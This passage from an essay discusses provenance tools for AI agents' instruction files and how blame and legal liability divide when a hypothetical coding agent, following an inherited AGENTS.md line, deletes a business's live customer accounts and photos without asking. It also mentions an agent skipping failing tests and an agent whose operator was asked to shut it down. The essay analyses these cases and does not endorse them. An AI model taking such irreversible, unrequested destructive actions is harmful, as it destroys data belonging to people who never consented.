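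Working provenance tools exist. *agent-trace CLI* supports Cursor and Claude Code, and uses hooks to save each record in a folder on the developer's computer. Developers can share the records through Git notes, which attach text to a commit without changing it. Git AI also uses Git notes and links each AI-written line to the prompt behind it. *agentdiff* stores the agent, the model, part of the prompt and the line numbers, and signs the record cryptographically.

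These tools depend on the agent to report what it wrote. Git AI's developers refuse to guess from a text's style whether a model produced it, which is wise, since the spelling and apostrophes in Rathbun's SOUL.md did little to establish who wrote it. A missing record does not show that a person wrote the text, because text pasted from a chatbot leaves no record, and neither does the work of an agent with no recording tool installed.

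As with commit marks, the record may also credit Claude with a rule that a person dictated. The linked conversation would show who dictated it, but only to people who can open it. Conversations may contain passwords or customers' data, so a company has good reasons not to share them or keep them indefinitely.

Git notes are also easy to lose. Git doesn't send them with ordinary commits unless somebody configures it to. Squashing a pull request creates a new commit, and notes on the old commits don't carry over unless a tool copies them. A signature protects the record from later changes, but it doesn't prevent these losses or make a false report true.

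### Testing whether a line caused an action

Suppose the payments tests failed on Tuesday, the agent skipped them, and a bug reached the shop's customers. Line 6 of the instruction file told the agent to skip them, but even a perfect record of who wrote that line wouldn't show that it had any effect. The agent might have skipped the tests anyway, and agents don't follow all instructions equally. Sharma cites a comparison of real AGENTS.md files with agents' commits, in which agents followed most instructions overall but followed some every time and others never.

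The team can find out more by running the task again without the line:

1. Restore the code, the failing tests and every instruction file as they were on Tuesday, including the developer's private files and auto memory.
2. Use the same model, the same version of the agent's software and the same request.
3. Run the task many times with line 6 and many times without it.
4. Count how often the agent skips the tests in each case.

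Suppose the agent skips them in 90 of 100 runs with the line and 15 of 100 without it. Ignoring sampling error, at most 15 of the 90 skips would have happened without the line, so at least 75 of them, or 83%, depended on it. If the team has reproduced Tuesday's conditions well, line 6 probably made the difference that day, but Tuesday's skip could have been one of those that would have happened anyway.

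Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated files had much the same design, but it showed how agents tend to behave across many projects. A team investigating an incident wants to know about a single run, which is harder to establish.

A model's output varies from run to run, so comparing one run with the line to one run without it isn't enough. At the rates above, the agent would skip the tests with the line and run them without it in only 77% of such pairs. If the line had no effect and the agent skipped the tests half the time regardless, a quarter of pairs would still show that pattern. Detecting rare harms takes far more runs. Suppose a line raises the chance that an agent deletes a database from zero to one in a thousand. Nine times out of ten, a hundred runs with the line would include no deletions.

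Few real rules leave as clear a sign as McMillan's `// @tracked` comment. Most teams want their agents to run the tests, for example, but most agents sometimes do so without being asked.

Removing a line can also affect an agent's performance for reasons unrelated to the line's meaning. Zarzycki cites a preprint by Zhang and colleagues in which random rules helped agents as much as carefully chosen ones. If that finding holds, an agent might do worse without line 6 merely because it has one fewer rule. A cautious experimenter would add a third set of runs, replacing line 6 with an irrelevant line of similar length.

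Redundant rules can mislead an investigator, just as they mislead a developer pruning a file. If the developer's CLAUDE.local.md contains "Don't hold up work for unreliable tests", removing line 6 might not change the agent's behavior. The team could expose the overlap by removing both rules, or by testing whether line 6 is enough to produce the behavior in an otherwise empty file. But the team has to suspect the overlap first, since it can't test every combination of rules.

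The test may also no longer work by the time anybody investigates. A company may have withdrawn or altered the model the agent used, and the mirror that line 5 depends on may be gone. A team that wants to be able to repeat a run has to save the complete text the model received, the model's version and the state of the code, only some of which is in the commit history.

Even a perfect experiment can't always divide responsibility between contributors. Suppose line 5 sends an agent to the mirror listed in `docs/mirrors.md`, and the agent installs a malicious package from it. Removing line 5 prevents the harm in every run because the agent never visits the mirror. Keeping line 5 but changing the listed address to a safe one also prevents the harm in every run. Each text is therefore 100% responsible by this measure, and more runs won't divide the blame between the person who added the line and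 the person who supplied the address.

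## Who answers for harm

Dividing the blame for a harm requires a view about who should have done what, and a hypothetical case makes such views easier to compare.

In March, a developer at the shop asks a coding agent to run the tests. They fail because accounts from earlier runs have filled up the test database. "Clear out the old accounts first," the developer types, "and put that in AGENTS.md." The agent adds a seventh line:

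```
7. Before running the tests, delete all accounts with no orders in the last 90 days.
```

This does no harm at the shop, where developers work with made-up customers. The line goes into a pull request that changes 40 files, and a hurried maintainer looks over the program code and merges everything.

By October, a small business that prints customers' photos on mugs is running its website on a copy of the shop's public code. The owner asks another agent to fix the search page. The agent loads AGENTS.md and, while preparing to run the tests, deletes 2,300 customers' accounts and the photos they had uploaded. The owner had connected the agent to the live database and has no backup. Some customers had no other copy of their photos.

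### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Suppose a generator, a framework, two developers and an agent have each edited an instruction file, and nobody has read all of it. The file includes one instruction to delete old accounts before testing and another to use whichever database the project's settings specify. Neither is dangerous alone, but if an agent follows both and deletes real accounts, each author can truthfully say that they added one reasonable line and didn't know about the other.

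Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 essay about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejects blaming either whoever is highest in the hierarchy or the whole group, because both approaches ignore what each person did. He would ask whether each official contributed to the outcome and whether they have a good excuse, such as compulsion or ignorance that wasn't their fault.

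Nobody was forced to edit the file, so most excuses would be claims of ignorance. Because a typical project's instructions take about four minutes to read, "I never read it" is a poor excuse for a maintainer in charge of the file, and a better one for an outsider who once corrected a single line. But the shop's maintainers could not have learned by reading the file that a mug seller was going to connect their code and an agent to a live database.

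Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap" (2004) is a different problem. Matthias argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning in use may act on rules that nobody wrote, so it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of its actions.

This argument mostly doesn't apply to an instruction file. Line 7 is a plain English sentence that several people could have read and deleted. The gap concerns only the model's judgement, since nobody could be certain the second agent would apply a rule about testing to a live database.

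A common reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they couldn't predict the particular accident. Sven Nyholm suggests treating what a robot does as part of a collaboration that people lead, and asking who set its goals, who supervises it and who can stop it. In the deletion case, the mug seller fills all three roles. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers several things, including blame, a duty to explain and a duty to prevent, and that each can have its own gap. That distinction applies here, because the mug seller owes the customers an explanation whoever is to blame, and the shop's maintainers ought to remove line 7 even if they did nothing wrong.

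### The maintainer who merged it and the ones who kept it

Before the merge, line 7 was only a suggestion. The maintainer had the authority to reject it, and approval would mean little if the approver didn't have to answer for the result. Being in a hurry is a weak excuse, because the pull request could have waited until Monday.

The first argument against blaming the maintainer is Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the impact to protect the driver. Similarly, a person who works with an automated system can take the blame and protect the system, despite having had little control over it. Here the maintainer had to review 40 changed files alone. Line 7 was also correct for the shop, so a careful reviewer might have merged it too, in which case the maintainer's hurry was careless but did not change the outcome.

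The other maintainers did not approve line 7, but they kept publishing it for seven months, and only they could correct it for everyone who would copy the code later. If the team has the kind of decision procedure that makes it a group agent, the project itself could answer for the line, even after everyone who was there in March has left.

This is a lot to expect of people who give their work away. Chakrabarti's findings suggest that within a few commits the maintainers may not have known what the line was for. If users blamed the maintainers for every line, their simplest response would be to stop publishing AGENTS.md. Deleting line 7 in June also wouldn't have protected a mug seller who copied the code in May and never updated it.

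### The operator who ran the agent

The mug seller chose the agent, profits from its work, and was the only person who knew the accounts were real. Any of three ordinary precautions would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller: a separate test database, a database login without the right to delete, or a backup.

The mug seller can be excused for not foreseeing this rule. It came with the download, many small business owners have never heard of AGENTS.md, and nobody who asks for a repair to a search page expects 2,300 accounts to disappear. But the mug seller is still responsible for keeping the only copy of other people's photos where any mistake, even an ordinary bug, could destroy it.

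### The toolmaker

Line 7 would have had no effect without the agent's software, although the company behind the agent didn't write the line. OpenAI encourages the practice that produced the line, and Claude Code's preamble gives the whole file extra weight. A toolmaker can also protect all its customers at once, for instance by having the agent ask before any mass deletion, while maintainers and operators can only fix their own projects.

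Some lawyers would go further and hold AI companies strictly liable, so that they pay for harm even when they have been careful. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues for this in a commentary on frontier AI labs. One objection is that strict liability would inhibit innovation. LawAI replies that developers would pay only for the harm they cause. But this assumes that somebody can tell which harm the developer caused, and that is in dispute in the deletion case.

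The toolmaker's best defense is that it can't vet millions of files and has to let projects set their own rules. If the shop's agent had refused to clear out the test accounts, the shop would have complained that it didn't follow instructions. Anthropic's customers can also block dangerous commands through permission settings. These points defend the toolmaker better against blame for the wording of line 7 than against blame for the agent's failure to ask before acting, because an agent can follow a project's rules and still stop before it does something irreversible that its user never mentioned.

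### Shares in proportion to control and knowledge

Perhaps everybody should answer in proportion to what they could have done and what they knew.

| Party | What they could have done | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| The developer who corrected the agent | Checked the agent's wording | What the rule was for |
| The maintainer who merged it | Rejected the line | Only what was in the pull request |
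| The other maintainers | Deleted the line later | Perhaps nothing about it |
| The toolmaker | Made the agent ask first | That agents tend to obey these files, but nothing about line 7 |
| The mug seller | Restricted the agent, kept a backup | That the accounts were real |

The developer knew what the rule was for and the mug seller knew what was in the database, but nobody knew both. This is the strongest reason for sharing responsibility, because blaming only one of them ignores something that person had no way of knowing. On these facts, the mug seller's share looks the largest, since the precautions were easy to take and didn't require knowing about line 7.

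Setting the shares is difficult, and dividing money, unlike dividing blame, also depends on whether each party can pay. Suppose the customers lost €10,000 and a court assigned half to the mug seller, a fifth to the toolmaker and the rest to people at the shop. If the mug seller went bankrupt and paid nothing, the customers would be left €5,000 short. Many legal systems address this with joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any liable party. The toolmaker might then pay €10,000 and try to recover €8,000 from the others, including the €5,000 the mug seller can't pay.

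### The agent that edited its own rules

The developer asked for a rule about old accounts in a test database. The first agent chose the dangerous wording when it wrote "all accounts" and didn't mention test data. The second agent could see both the rule and the database settings, which no person in the case did, so it had the best chance of noticing the mistake.

An agent can be answerable without being punished. People can ask it for its reasons, correct it, and check whether it behaves differently. But the session that wrote line 7 has ended, the one that deleted the accounts may have used another company's model, and neither has any money. Blaming the agent also lets everyone else avoid blame. Even after the agent MJ Rathbun apologized, Shambaugh had to ask its operator to shut it down. In practice, holding an agent answerable means expecting its operator to restrict it and its maker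 to improve it.

### Facts that would change the verdict

| If responsibility belongs to | The verdict on the case | A fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever approved the line | The hurried maintainer | Someone added line 7 after the review |
| The operator | The mug seller | The agent had reported that it was using a test copy |
| Those who kept the file | All the maintainers | The mug seller copied the code the day after the merge |
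| The toolmaker | The second agent's maker | The mug seller had switched off a prompt that asks before deletions |
| Everyone, by control and knowledge | Mostly the mug seller | A maintainer knew that other businesses ran the code with live data |
| The agent, in part | The first agent, for its wording | The developer dictated line 7 word for word |

Some facts would reduce the disagreement. If the second agent had asked "Delete 2,300 accounts?" and the mug seller had clicked yes without reading, almost everyone would put most of the blame on the mug seller. If another business had reported a near miss in June and the maintainers had ignored it, they would have a much weaker defense, because they could no longer say they didn't know about the problem.

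### Negligence and automated systems

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a project instruction file, so a dispute over line 7 would depend on general law, chiefly negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care and broke it, and that this caused the damage. The customers would have a fairly straightforward claim against the mug seller, who was looking after their photos. A claim against the maintainers would be much harder, since they had no dealings with the customers and may not owe them a duty.

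An AI system isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Companies have had little success in treating it as a separate party. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal heard a claim from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The decision concerned a small claim and binds no other court, but its reasoning would apply easily to the mug seller.

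Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else was at fault. It is unclear whether a maintainer who merges a line into AGENTS.md has "modified" an AI system.

The mug seller is also likely to be responsible under European data protection law. Accidental destruction of personal data counts as a breach, and a business that holds such data must take appropriate security measures, which can include being able to restore it.

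### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has replaced its 1985 rules on defective products. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Coding agents change constantly, so an agent released before that date could come under the directive later. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a substantially modified product as essentially new, while a smaller update presumably doesn't create a new product.

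Suppose the deletion happens in October 2027, with an agent first released that summer. Under the directive, software counts as a product even when people use it over the internet, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it wasn't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The customers could argue that an agent that deletes live accounts while repairing a search page is defective. Warnings in the documentation wouldn't be enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

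The people who wrote and kept line 7 are better protected. The directive excludes information, including the content of digital files and "the mere source code of software", and a text file of instructions looks a lot like information. The exception for files that control machinery, such as a design for a 3D printer, covers only files for making physical objects, so it does not cover line 7, although line 7 controls a machine in a similar way. A claimant could argue instead that AGENTS.md is a component of the shop's software, since components can be intangible. No court has tested either argument.

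The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who publish code as a hobby aren't liable under it. It is less clear whether the shop is exempt, because it is a business, and supplying something free of charge can still be a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in that software.

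An ordinary rule like line 7 probably wouldn't make the shop liable as a manufacturer, though the toolmaker might argue that adding it changed the product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. But unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee it, and makers of coding agents expect people to write instruction files.

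A better argument for the toolmaker is that AGENTS.md was never its component, because a manufacturer doesn't consent to a component merely by making it technically possible to add one. This argument wouldn't cover a preamble or a generator's template, which the toolmaker supplies.

The directive also limits compensation to natural persons, and it covers destroyed data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. This excludes the mug seller's order records. A customer's family photos should qualify, although a defendant might point out that the mug seller was using them commercially. If the customer can download the photos again for free, there may be no loss to compensate.

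For customers who do qualify, several provisions make a claim easier:

- **Evidence.** A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so.
- **Proof.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption. A customer might therefore win without rerunning the agent a hundred times.
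- **Several causes.** The toolmaker's liability to the customers doesn't shrink because the maintainer or the mug seller also contributed. Where several manufacturers are liable, the customers can claim the full amount from any of them.

The directive leaves carelessness by operators or maintainers to national law. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims over such carelessness easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews the MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system.

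England and Wales may partly follow the EU. The Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether AI systems and models should count as products, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). Open-source software wouldn't be exempt merely for being open source, and the ordinary rules would apply if somebody supplied it commercially.

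### Proposals in the United States

Members of the US Congress have proposed several liability rules for AI, but none is law. The strongest recent bill on frontier AI, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

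In the deletion case, much could depend on the word "unintended". Neither the mug seller nor the model's developer intended the deletion. But the agent did exactly what line 7 instructed, so the developer could argue that it worked as intended and that the instruction was at fault. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, has a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm.

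Other proposals would divide liability between developers and users. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would do this for hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what the agent could do and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. The bill probably wouldn't help the mug seller's customers, because the agent had permission to use the database.

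The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Dick Durbin in 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems generally. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a deployer (someone who puts the system to use) could be liable for intentionally misusing it or for changing its purpose or design without the developer's authorisation. Developers offer instruction files as a feature, so adding a line to one would rarely be unauthorised. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill with a similar rule. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that deployers who substantially modify a product would count as developers, and that developers and deployers could be jointly liable.

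The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model bill for US states that would treat frontier developers as manufacturers unless a third party has substantially altered the AI model. Line 7 changes only the model's input, so under this wording the developer would probably remain the manufacturer.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would let some developers gain immunity from certain lawsuits by publishing, among other things, the system prompt and other instructions that shape a model's behaviour, according to VentureBeat. Professionals who use AI would stay liable to their clients. A toolmaker could publish its own preamble and templates under such a rule, but not every AGENTS.md its customers write.

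### What vendors' terms assign to users

While legislators discuss making AI companies liable, contracts are shifting the risk to customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Under such terms, the mug seller would struggle to recover anything from the toolmaker, even for a deletion nobody requested.

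The shop's maintainers probably have similar protection, because common open-source licences disclaim liability for the code and the mug seller took it on those terms.

The customers agreed to neither document. In the EU, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person under the new directive. The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, and a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. Until rules like these apply, the customers can most easily claim against the mug seller, who may have to compensate them and then find that both the toolmaker and the shop have excluded any claim.
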